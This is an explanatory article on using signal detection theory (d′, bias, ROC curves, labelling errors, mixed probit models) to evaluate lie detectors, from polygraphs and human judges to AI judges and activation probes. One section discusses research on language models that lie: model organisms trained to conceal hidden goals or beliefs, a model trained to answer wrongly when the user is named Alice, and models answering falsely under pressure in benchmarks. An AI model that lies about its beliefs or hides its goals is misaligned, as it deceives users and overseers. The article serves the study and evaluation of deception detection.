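# Signal detection theory for evaluating lie detectors: discriminability, bias and decision thresholds

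## How signal detection theory separates telling lies apart from a readiness to call them

A lie detector is a person, an instrument or a program that sorts statements, or the people who make them, into lies and truths. Signal detection theory is a statistical theory of how such two-way decisions are made from uncertain evidence. Researchers use it to evaluate lie detectors because it splits their performance into two quantities. Discriminability is how well the evidence separates lies from truths. Response bias is the tendency to answer "lie" or "truth" regardless of the evidence. A detector that catches 90 of every 100 lies may have good evidence or may call nearly everything a lie, and researchers can't tell which from that figure alone.

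### A score and a cutoff

The oldest lie detector is a human judge, such as a juror, a police officer or a student in an experiment, who hears a statement and forms an impression of it. A polygraph records skin response, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner or a computer then adds up a numerical score from the traces. A text or voice classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to give each new transcript or recording a numerical score.

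Two more kinds of lie detector are used in artificial intelligence research. An AI judge is a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, that reads a statement or conversation and rates how likely the speaker is to be lying. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers build probes to detect lies by the model itself.

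Each of these detectors reduces its evidence to a score and answers "lie" when the score is above a threshold, or cutoff. In the usual polygraph scheme, which the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes, the examiner grades each comparison between questions from −3 to +3, and the chart counts as deceptive only if the total reaches a fixed limit. With a classifier or a probe, the score is a number in a file, and anyone with access to the file can apply a different cutoff.

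In signal detection theory, a human judge has an inner impression of falsehood that varies by degrees, and answers "lie" when the impression is strong enough. The strength of the impression is the score, and the strength needed to answer "lie" is the cutoff. Experimenters mostly see only the answer. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the results of 384 separate groups of judges, of which 277 gave only a verdict of lie or truth, 92 rated statements on a scale, and 15 did both. For most human judges, then, researchers have to infer the score and the cutoff from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using the mathematics below.

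The theory began with radar and sonar, where an operator must decide whether a faint trace is a target or noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan developed it in the 1950s: Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of an ideal detector, and Spike Tanner carried their ideas into psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. Psychophysicists already had a similar idea. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels a little heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, because the nervous system is noisy. On that view, a person who picks the wrong weight is reporting a real sensation, not guessing. The theory has since spread to fields including medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and product inspection.

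### Four outcomes, two rates

A statement is either a lie or truthful, and the detector answers either "lie" or "truth", which leaves four possible outcomes. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, give them these names:

| | Answer: "lie" | Answer: "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is a lie** | hit | miss |
| **Statement is truthful** | false alarm | correct rejection |

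Medical writers call the same four outcomes true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative. "Positive" here means that the test indicated deception.

Two proportions summarise the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of lies that the detector calls lies, so H = hits ÷ (hits + misses). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of truthful statements that it calls lies, so F = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections). The miss and correct-rejection rates follow from these, since a detector that catches 45% of lies misses the other 55%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how many lies the evaluator put into the test, provided that the kinds of lies and truths stay the same.

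A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, and vice versa. The computational notebook *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) uses a synthetic copy of data from an experiment in which each participant watched 20 lies and 20 truths. The fourth and sixth participants in its table each caught 9 of the 20 lies, a hit rate of 0.45. The fourth did better because they called only 2 truths lies (false alarms), while the sixth called 4, but counting only the lies caught would rank them as equals. The third participant caught 10 lies, more than either, but also called 13 of the 20 truths lies.

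Writers on lie detection use the word "sensitivity" in two senses. In medicine, sensitivity is the hit rate, and specificity is the share of truthful cases that the test clears. The National Research Council follows that usage for the polygraph. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is the separation between lies and truths, and Vuorre and Zloteanu use the word in that sense for human judges. A machine that answers "lie" every time has a medical sensitivity of 100% but cannot tell a lie from a truth. Calling the medical quantity "hit rate" and the theoretical one "discriminability" avoids the confusion.

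### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a detector scores several thousand lies and several thousand truths, and the scores for each set are plotted as a histogram. If the detector works at all, the lies will score higher on average. The histograms will still overlap, because some liars are calm, some honest people are frightened, and some false sentences look much like true ones to a classifier. The National Research Council illustrates this overlap with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In its example, a cutoff at a pressure of 20 catches 90% of diseased eyes but also flags 50% of healthy ones.

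The threshold is a vertical line through this picture. The share of the lie histogram to the right of the line is the hit rate, and the share of the truth histogram to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line left raises both rates and moving it right lowers both, so no move can raise hits while lowering false alarms. That requires better evidence, which would move the histograms farther apart. Some detectors, such as polygraph examiners, use two lines and return "inconclusive" for a score between them, but each line works the same way.

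Discriminability is how well separated the histograms are, which depends on what the instrument or judge can detect. Bias depends on where someone chose to place the line. The National Research Council describes polygraph thresholds as "policy choices", but found that people who ran polygraph programmes often missed this. It reports little awareness of the concept among the government agencies it consulted, and suspects that some practitioners resist the idea because a movable cutoff makes the test sound less scientific. In the Council's view, having a movable cutoff does not make a test less objective.

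Only the cutoff's position relative to the histograms matters, so adding ten points to every score has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by ten points. The National Research Council worried that an examiner can keep to the official cutoff on the scoring sheet but effectively lower it by changing the test conditions so that the person being examined reacts more strongly.

The units of the score also don't matter, because stretching or shifting the scale changes neither H nor F as long as the cutoff moves with it. A polygraph total, a rating out of ten and the raw output of a probe can therefore all go on one scale. Its natural unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

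### The formulas for d′ and c

The simplest version of the theory assumes that both histograms follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and have the same standard deviation. Under this "equal-variance normal" model, the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, fully describes discriminability. This distance is called d′ ("d prime"). The curves coincide when d′ is 0 and overlap only at their sides when it is 2.

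Calculating d′ from H and F requires the function z. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have z built in, as NORM.S.INV in Excel.

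The z function is necessary because moving a threshold by the same distance can change the share of cases beyond it by very different amounts. Moving it one standard deviation from the centre of a bell curve changes the share by 34 percentage points, while moving it from two to three standard deviations out changes the share by about 2. The z function converts these shares back into distances, measured in standard deviations.

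In this derivation, the truth curve is centred at 0 and the lie curve at d′, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at t.

- A truthful statement scores above t with a probability equal to the area to the left of −t, so z(F) = −t.
- The lie curve is the same curve moved d′ to the right, so z(H) = d′ − t.

Subtracting the first from the second makes t disappear:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

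That disappearance is the point of the whole exercise. Wherever the threshold was, the difference between the two z values gives back the same separation. Adding them gives d′ − 2t, and minus one half of this is t − d′/2, which is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the curves:

**c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]**

When c is 0, the threshold is halfway between the peaks and the detector makes both kinds of error at the same rate. A positive c puts the threshold to the right of the midpoint and biases the detector towards "truth", while a negative c biases it towards "lie".

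For the fourth participant in Vuorre and Zloteanu's data, H = 0.45 and F = 0.10. The z values are −0.126 and −1.282, which gives a d′ of 1.16 and a c of +0.70. The sixth participant has the same hit rate but an F of 0.20, which gives a d′ of 0.72 and a c of +0.48. The third has a d′ of −0.39. A negative value means that this person found truths more suspect than lies, and with so few statements it can arise by chance alone. High values are uncertain for the same reason. One more false alarm would have lowered the fourth participant's d′ from 1.16 to about 0.91, so a ranking of individuals based on 40 statements each deserves little trust.

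Published values of c need care because conventions differ. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula without the minus sign, so its tabled values have the opposite sign to those given here. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve (for a lie detector, the truth curve) instead of from the midpoint between the two curves. In his worked example, an observer has 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal. Landy reports a criterion of +0.385, while the formula above gives −0.20, a mild leaning towards "yes". d′ is 1.17 under either convention.

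When the equal-variance assumption fails, d′ depends on the threshold. Suppose that truths have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while lies have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For the same detector, the formula gives a d′ of 0.83 with a threshold at 0.5 and 1.33 with a threshold at 2. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that real data often depart from the assumption. A d′ from a single pair of rates is best read as the separation if the two curves are equally wide, and one pair of rates cannot show whether they are.

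The formula also fails when a detector makes no errors of one kind, since z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The standard remedy is to count half an error instead of none. A detector that catches 15 of 20 lies and raises no false alarms on 20 truths then has an F of 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025 and a d′ of 2.6. With no false alarms on 200 truths, F would be 0.0025 and d′ 3.5. Most of the difference comes from the size of the test, so a large d′ based on zero false alarms in a small sample is partly an artefact of the correction. Landy mentions a less biased variant that adds half a trial to all four cells, even when none is empty. Zloteanu and Vuorre prefer to avoid corrections by fitting one statistical model to all the judges at once, so that the other judges' data help estimate d′ for a judge with an empty cell.

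### Two judges with equal ability

The averages from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis make a good worked example. Their judges had no training and no equipment, and they assessed strangers in real time. On average they called 47% of lies lies and 61% of truths truths, which comes to 54% correct when half the statements are lies. So H = 0.47, and F = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39. The z values are −0.075 and −0.279. Then

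d′ = −0.075 − (−0.279) ≈ 0.20

c = −½(−0.075 − 0.279) ≈ +0.18

The peaks of the two curves are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the curves share about 92% of their area. The positive c is the truth bias, the tendency of human judges to call most statements true. (The rates before rounding, 47.55% and 61.34%, give a d′ of about 0.23. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. An average of d′ values need not equal the d′ of average rates, because z is not a straight line.)

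A second judge is suspicious where the first is trusting. This judge correctly identifies 61% of lies but only 47% of truths, so H = 0.61 and F = 0.53. The z values are +0.279 and +0.075, d′ is again 0.20, and c is −0.18. On a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, the suspicious judge also scores 54%. Both judges get the same amount of information from what they hear and differ only in how much evidence they need before they say "lie".

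If both judges assess 1,000 statements, of which 900 are lies, the trusting judge classifies 423 lies and 61 truths correctly, a total of 484, or 48%. The suspicious judge classifies 549 lies and 47 truths correctly, a total of 596, or 60%. An evaluator with only these scores would hire the suspicious judge and send the trusting one for training. With 900 truths and 100 lies, the trusting judge would score 60% and the suspicious judge 48%. The table adds a third judge with the same d′ and no bias.

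| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | Correct, 10% lies | Correct, 50% lies | Correct, 90% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.18 | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Neutral | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Suspicious | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 48% | 54% | 60% |

The neutral judge scores the same in every population, because this judge is right equally often about lies and about truths. For everyone else, percent correct mixes three ingredients. If b is the base rate, the share of lies among the statements, then

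percent correct = b × H + (1 − b) × (1 − F)

and H and F each depend on both d′ and c. One number cannot be unpicked into three. At the extreme, a machine that always answers "lie" scores 90% on the test with 900 lies and beats all three judges.

Testing with equal numbers of lies and truths keeps the base rate from affecting accuracy, as does averaging the hit rate with the share of truths called truths, a measure known as balanced accuracy. Bias still affects both scores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example from memory research, in which people sort faces into ones they have seen before and new ones. One person correctly classifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they distinguish old faces from new equally well. The ten-point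 gap arises because the second person says "old" more readily, with a c of −1.

In research on human lie detection, this objection is weaker than it first seems. Bond and DePaulo found a correlation of .988 between percent correct and d′ across their 207 groups, and concluded that this should reassure the many researchers who had reported percentages. Zloteanu and Vuorre acknowledge the correlation but maintain that the two measures serve different purposes, since percent correct records performance on a task and d′ estimates an ability.

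The near-perfect agreement arose because the base rate could not affect percent correct and because discriminability was very low. Of the 384 groups in the full collection, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths, and Bond and DePaulo in any case defined percent correct as the unweighted average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. When discriminability is so low that the curves almost coincide, moving the threshold barely changes the score on a balanced test. At a d′ of 0.20, shifting c from 0 to −1 lowers the balanced score from 54% to about 52%, compared with a drop of ten points in the face example. Percentages were therefore a safe measure for weak judges in balanced experiments, but they can mislead when the detector is strong or when lies are rare or common in the population.

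Even in the human studies, groups that caught more lies tended to recognize fewer truths, with a correlation of −.53 between the two rates. Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in where the judges put their thresholds. Ranking those studies by the percentage of lies caught would therefore mostly have ranked them by how suspicious their judges were.

### The path of the moving threshold

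Each threshold yields one pair of rates, called the detector's operating point. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing counts as a lie, to the top right, where everything does. Guessing gives points on the diagonal. Someone who calls a random 80% of statements lies will catch 80% of the lies and wrongly accuse 80% of the truthful. In the National Research Council's example of a moderately good test, a lenient threshold catches 50% of deceivers and accuses 12% of the truthful, a balanced one gives 72.5% and 27.5%, and a suspicious one gives 88% and 50%. All three points lie on one curve. The area under the curve (AUC), which the Council calls A, measures discriminability independently of any threshold, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.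 The test in the example has an AUC of 0.8. Landy shows that the AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. Under the equal-variance normal model, the difference between two such scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is the area of a standard bell curve to the left of d′/√2. The trusting judge and the suspicious judge both have an AUC of about 0.56.

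## Deciding what counts as a lie and checking the labels

Calculating a hit rate (H) or a false-alarm rate (F) requires knowing which statements were lies. Researchers call this knowledge ground truth, and they use it to label each case "lie" or "truth". Because d′, c and the ROC curve all come from H and F, any mistake in the labels affects them too. The labels must also come from a source other than the detector. The National Research Council made independently determined truth one of six conditions for taking a polygraph study seriously. Of the 194 studies it examined, only 57 met its minimum standards and gave usable figures on accuracy.

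### One set of results, two definitions

An evaluator first has to decide what the detector is for. The US Department of Energy screened staff at its weapons laboratories with a polygraph test on espionage, sabotage, leaks of classified information and unauthorised contact with foreigners. Officials told the National Research Council that the programme was meant to find serious security breaches, not small lapses such as leaving a secure computer on during a short absence. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 reacted strongly enough to need more charts or a repeat test. All 85 then admitted to a minor infraction, and the department cleared them.

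Under the stated target, these were 85 false alarms, unless one of the 85 was hiding something worse. Some people in the programme cited the admissions as proof of high accuracy. That would be fair if the target were any infraction, however small. But then everyone who had committed a small infraction and showed no reaction was a miss, and the examiners seemed to count those people as correctly cleared. Applying the broad definition to people who reacted and the narrow one to people who didn't makes almost any result count as correct.

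The admissions also mean little because there was no comparison group of people who had passed but were questioned as if they had failed. The Council heard many times that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 had done so. Under the broad definition, the test then caught 85 of them, a hit rate of 4.5%. An examiner who chose 85 people at random and pressed them equally hard could have expected about 81 admissions. Under the narrow definition, the false-alarm rate was about 4%, and the hit rate is unknown because the figures include no known spy.

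The same problem can arise over a single answer. *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002) recounts a Canadian police case in which a suspect denied stealing a diamond ring and failed the test. It emerged that his brother had stolen the ring and the suspect had sold it. The psychologists Patrick and Iacono counted the result as a false alarm because his answer was literally true. Another researcher, Honts, objected that the man had meant to deceive the examiner about the theft. Both labels are defensible, but evaluators have to choose one rule and apply it consistently.

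### Where labels for human lies come from

Labels are most certain for instructed lies, where an experimenter tells some participants to lie and others to tell the truth. In a mock crime, the usual design for polygraph research, some participants carry out a pretend theft and everyone denies it. But the experimenter has permitted these lies, and participants face only minor consequences if they fail. According to the National Research Council, laboratory examiners also test people during or right after the event, before memory or emotion can fade. The Council found only one laboratory study of this kind with stakes that mattered to the participants' lives outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to be useful.

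Nobody knows whether the low stakes of mock crimes raise or lower measured accuracy. Fear of discovery might make real liars react more strongly and so be easier to detect, but fear of a false accusation might also make honest people react more strongly. Accuracy varies between studies even when researchers know who lied. Kircher, Horowitz and Raskin (1988), in *Meta-analysis of Mock Crime Studies of the Control Question Polygraph Technique*, reviewed 14 mock-crime studies and found accuracies ranging from chance to 100%. They examined sampling error, the participants and the incentives for passing, among other factors, as possible explanations.

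An experimenter can get more realistic lies by giving people a chance to cheat, secretly recording who does, and then questioning everyone. The liars in such a study chose to lie and have something to hide. But because participants sort themselves into liars and truth-tellers, a detector may pick up some other difference between people who cheat and people who don't. Mock-crime experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to lie or tell the truth. If the secret record misses some of the cheating, those cheaters' denials will be labeled as truthful.

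Real criminal cases supply real lies with high stakes, but the researcher has to find out afterwards who was guilty. The usual evidence is a confession, either by the person tested or by someone else. The Council found only seven field studies that met its conditions, and it describes their labels as relatively reliable but imperfect. Examiners can be lenient when confirming their own verdicts. Krapohl and colleagues report that Patrick and Iacono found a case that an examiner had marked as confirmed because the suspect, after failing the test, admitted to a different crime from the one in the questions.

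### When a failed test produces the confession

A more serious problem with confessions is that examiners normally interrogate only the people who fail. A guilty person who passes seldom confesses later, and so rarely enters a sample of confirmed cases. An innocent person who fails rarely confesses either, and that case stays unresolved unless the real culprit is found. Both kinds of error therefore tend to drop out of the data. Iacono concluded that a typical examiner will build up "a personal record of almost unblemished accuracy". If only people who failed ever confessed, even a coin toss used in place of the polygraph would have a measured hit rate of 100%.

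In a milder example from the National Research Council, 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the test and 100 pass. Police get confessions from 30% of those who fail and 10% of those who pass.

| | Fail | Pass | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confess | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The true hit rate is 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. Because people who fail the test are three times as likely to confess, the odds among confirmed cases are 6 to 1, or 86%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, this rise would lift d′ from 1.71 to 2.35 with no improvement in the test. By the same calculation, a true hit rate of 80% (4 to 1) would become 92% (12 to 1).

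Medical researchers call this kind of distortion verification bias. It arises when a test result affects which patients doctors investigate further, and the evaluator then judges the test against the results of those investigations.

Researchers disagree about how much verification bias affects real polygraph samples. Krapohl and colleagues, from the Defense Department's polygraph institute and the FBI, searched US Army criminal files for guilty suspects whose guilt was established without their own confession. They found 61, identified by evidence such as urine tests or surveillance tapes, and compared them with 177 who had confessed. A computer scored all the charts, and the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly. In an earlier study of Secret Service cases, Raskin and colleagues found that confessors' scores were about 20% more deceptive, but the unconfirmed cases were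 still far beyond the threshold.

This is fair evidence that confessors do not always have unusually clear charts. It is weaker evidence about the suspects who matter most in the Council's example, guilty people who pass the test and are never caught. All 61 had been caught, and a failed test may have encouraged investigators to keep looking. The Army also interrogated suspects some days before the polygraph and usually did not test those who confessed then, so the suspects most ready to confess were missing from the sample. The researchers found only 16 usable cases of innocent suspects.

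The clean way to label the cases is to give the test, file the result without acting on it, and later use the same method to establish the truth about everyone. The psychologist David Lykken proposed this for the FBI, but Krapohl and colleagues doubted that the bureau would set aside one of its tools in serious cases. The National Research Council suggests an easier design. Researchers mix the charts of confessed spies who were caught by other means with the charts of randomly chosen people from the same screening programmes, and scorers who don't know the facts read them all.

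### What makes a statement by an AI system a lie

Someone evaluating a language model often knows that a statement is false and has to find out whether the model believed it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie, as is common, as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They add that the model must hold this belief in the same context in which it makes the statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on a narrower target, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. For them, a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it will do.

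Either definition rules out simple error, such as a wrong answer about an event that happened after the model's training data ends, but a trained reflex is much harder to rule out. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A model that some researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice probably resembles the dog. Researchers can test this by changing what the listener seems to believe and checking whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

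Role-play is another source of false labels. Language models resist lying in their normal role as an assistant, so experimenters often put them in a story. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the US president whether a breach has occurred. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene from a thriller in which the agent assures the president that all is secure. This reply would be labelled dishonest under MASK, but an author who writes a lying character is not lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts looked like real ones, all except the small Gemma model rated most of MASK far less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. They concede that asking the question may have alerted the models that the prompts were artificial.

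A prompt can also change what the model believes. The same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing nearly always worked with the MASK characters. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect, which is evidence against Gemini merely following instructions. If the prompt did change the model's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a detector would be right not to flag it.

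These cases are hard to label because observers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. With an animal, they can often infer beliefs from actions because they have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. In a plain conversation with a model, they also have no actions to compare with its words. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception needed to test a detector.

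### Proving a hidden belief

One response is to label answers using the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model writes down a plan to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it is lying. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but point out that every lie without a written plan is then labelled honest. A detector that only recognises talk of deception would score very well on those labels.

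Another response is to build a model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour such as lying about a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the builders must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, and any method that can show this is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in some setting, and a detector that succeeds on them may not succeed on lies that no method can expose.

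Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three families, the builders had checked only that the deceptive behaviour appeared. The best-supported case was a model that hides its apparent belief about the user's gender. Its builders had tested it on questions where gender matters but nobody asks about it, which is a good way to distinguish a belief from a learned response. In further tests of this kind, the version trained to treat users as female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues also trained their own models and kept only answers whose chain of thought showed the belief. This filter favours any detector that reads the chain of thought, much as confession samples favour the polygraph.

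Confessions by AI systems are no more reliable as labels. Cooney and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, a common base for model organisms, before anyone had given it a secret goal. They asked it 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training, and it falsely confessed four times, including answering "yes" to having a hidden objective.

A detector can still be useful even if the model has no settled beliefs. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the modest aim of helping auditors catch harmful behaviour from the ambitious aim of establishing what a model believes. For the modest aim, the label can record whether the behaviour occurred. Smith and colleagues grant that detectors trained on simple cases may work on strategic deception, but object that nobody can currently test whether they do.

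### What wrong labels do to the numbers

Suppose that a detector has a true hit rate of 0.80 and a true false-alarm rate of 0.10, and that 10% of the labels in each class are wrong for reasons unrelated to its scores. Of every 100 cases labelled "lie", 90 are lies and 10 are truths. The detector flags 72 of the lies and one of the truths, so the measured hit rate is 0.73. Of every 100 cases labelled "truth", it flags nine of the 90 truths and eight of the 10 lies, so the measured false-alarm rate is 0.17. If e is the share of wrong labels in each class, then

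measured H = (1 − e) × H + e × F

measured F = (1 − e) × F + e × H

| Wrong labels in each class | Measured H | Measured F | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.11 | 2.06 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.17 | 1.57 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.12 |

Random label errors make a detector look worse than it is, whereas confession samples make it look better because the errors in those samples depend on the test result. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would seem to miss a tenth of lies and falsely accuse a tenth of truthful people. An evaluator who knows e can correct for random errors by solving the two equations for H and F. To estimate e, the evaluator has to relabel a random sample of cases using a better method.

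Error rates of this size occur in practice. In one dataset from Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors, models answer questions about dangerous biology after being told that a correct answer will help to build a weapon. A model that answers correctly in neutral settings but wrongly under this pressure counts as lying. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B samples, and it disagreed with 13% of the labels on "honest" cases and 34% on "lying" cases. A mistake in the key does not always make the label wrong, because a model that believed the key's mistaken answer would still be lying if it gave a different one. But if every disagreement were a wrong label, the detector in the table would have a measured H of 0.56, a measured F of 0.19 and a d′ of only 1.03.

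At a strict threshold, far fewer labelling errors are enough to spoil a result. Suppose 10,000 cases are labelled "honest", but 100 of them, or 1%, are lies. A detector with a hit rate of 0.80 and a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about 10 of the 9,900 truths and 80 of the 100 lies. The evaluator counts 90 false alarms and reports a rate of 0.9%, nine times the true rate. A detector with the same hit rate and no false alarms would still get 0.8%, so the evaluator could barely tell the two apart. If 1% of the cases labelled "lie" were truths, the measured hit rate would fall only from 0.80 to 0.79.

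Rereading only the 90 alarms and moving the 80 real lies into the other class makes the false-alarm rate about right, but it reintroduces verification bias in the hit rate, because the 20 lies that the detector missed stay in their original class. If the test began with 1,000 labelled lies and 800 hits, it now has 1,080 lies and 880 hits, which raises the hit rate from 80% to 81.5%. The evaluator can correct the hit rate by also rereading a random sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how many lies remain among them.

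## Measuring people and language models as judges of lies

Once statements have been labeled as lies or truths, an evaluator can measure how well people tell them apart. In a typical experiment, the experimenter plays a few dozen recorded statements to a group of judges, who each answer "lie" or "truth" for every statement. The experimenter wants to draw conclusions about people and lies in general from these samples of judges and statements. The choice of statements often adds more uncertainty to those conclusions than the choice of judges.

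### How many judges and how many statements

Some speakers seem dishonest whether or not they are lying, and others seem honest even when they lie. Researchers call this demeanour bias. If the liars in a set of recordings happen to look shifty and the truth-tellers don't, every judge who watches the set will appear to be good at catching lies. Adding more judges makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. The usual analysis calculates one score per judge and tests whether the average score differs from chance. It treats the judges as a sample but the statements as if no others existed, which Zloteanu and Vuorre call the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

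Zloteanu and Vuorre illustrate the problem with synthetic data, in which 106 judges each assess the same 20 lies and 20 truths. The data are not evidence about real judges. When Zloteanu and Vuorre calculate one score per judge, the average d′ is 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.10. When they also treat the statements as a sample, the average is still about zero, but the interval is about four times as wide, from −0.38 to 0.37. A researcher would conclude from the first interval that these judges can barely tell lies from truths, if at all. The second interval also includes the d′ of about 0.2 that Bond and DePaulo found in human judges generally, and values nearly twice as high.

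Nearly all the extra width comes from the statements. In this example, statements differ in how strongly they attract the answer "lie", with a standard deviation of 0.58 on the d′ scale. With n lies and n truths, this variation alone gives d′ a standard error of 0.58 × √(2/n). The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, and adding judges does not reduce it.

| Lies shown (and as many truths) | Margin on d′ from the choice of statements |
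|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.72 |
| 10 | ±0.51 |
| 20 | ±0.36 |
| 50 | ±0.23 |
| 100 | ±0.16 |
| 260 | ±0.10 |

If real statements vary this much, an experiment with 20 lies and 20 truths can't show that people with a d′ of 0.2 do better than chance. The variation in other collections of recordings will be higher or lower than 0.58, so the table is only a rough guide.

Zloteanu and Vuorre suggest recruiting more judges, since extra statements may tire the existing ones. In their example, more judges would barely narrow the interval. They cite a 2022 paper by Levine, Daiku and Masip, but according to its title, the number of senders (the people who make the statements) and the total number of judgments matter more than sample size. An experimenter can avoid tiring the judges by recording several hundred statements and giving each judge a different 40.

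More judges do help when comparing two groups. If trained and untrained judges watch the same recordings, a speaker who looks shifty affects both groups alike, and most of that effect cancels in the difference between their d′ scores. The differences among judges remain. In the synthetic data, the judges' true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.34, and chance adds error with a standard deviation of about 0.40 to any score based on 20 lies and 20 truths. With these figures, two groups of 50 judges would give a margin of error of about ±0.2 on the difference in d′, and two groups of 200 would give about ±0.1.

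Short tests also produce many hit rates or false-alarm rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which d′ is undefined. A judge with Bond and DePaulo's average rates who sees four lies and four truths has a 27% chance of at least one such rate. With 20 of each, the chance is negligible. Researchers who delete these judges lose the data with the most extreme rates.

Pooling all the judges' answers before calculating d′ avoids infinite values but introduces another error. Suppose two judges both have a d′ of 1, but one has a c of +1 and the other a c of −1. The cautious judge has an H of 0.31 and an F of 0.07, and the suspicious judge has an H of 0.93 and an F of 0.69. Their average H is 0.62 and their average F is 0.38, which give a d′ of 0.62 and a c of 0. The pooled d′ understates the ability of both judges, and the pooled c indicates no bias although both are strongly biased.

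### The mixed probit model, step by step

Zloteanu and Vuorre deal with these problems by modelling each answer instead of each judge's total. They use a mixed probit model. "Probit" means the model works with z values instead of percentages, and "mixed" means it combines averages for the whole group with deviations for individual judges and statements.

The first step describes an average judge and an average statement. Let x be +½ if the statement is a lie and −½ if it is truthful. The model is then a straight line:

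z(probability of answering "lie") = intercept + slope × x

For a lie, the left side is z(H), so z(H) = intercept + ½ slope. For a truth, z(F) = intercept − ½ slope. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives slope = z(H) − z(F), which is d′. Averaging the two gives intercept = ½[z(H) + z(F)], which is −c. An ordinary regression program therefore estimates both quantities at once, though the user has to reverse the sign of the intercept to get c. If x were coded 0 for truths and 1 for lies, the intercept would be z(F) instead.

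The second step gives every judge their own intercept and slope, and so their own c and d′. The third gives every statement its own shift, s, which makes all judges more or less likely to call it a lie. For judge j and statement i,

z(probability of answering "lie") = −cⱼ + d′ⱼ × x + sᵢ

The model assumes that the judges' values and the statements' shifts each follow a bell curve, and the program estimates the width of each curve.

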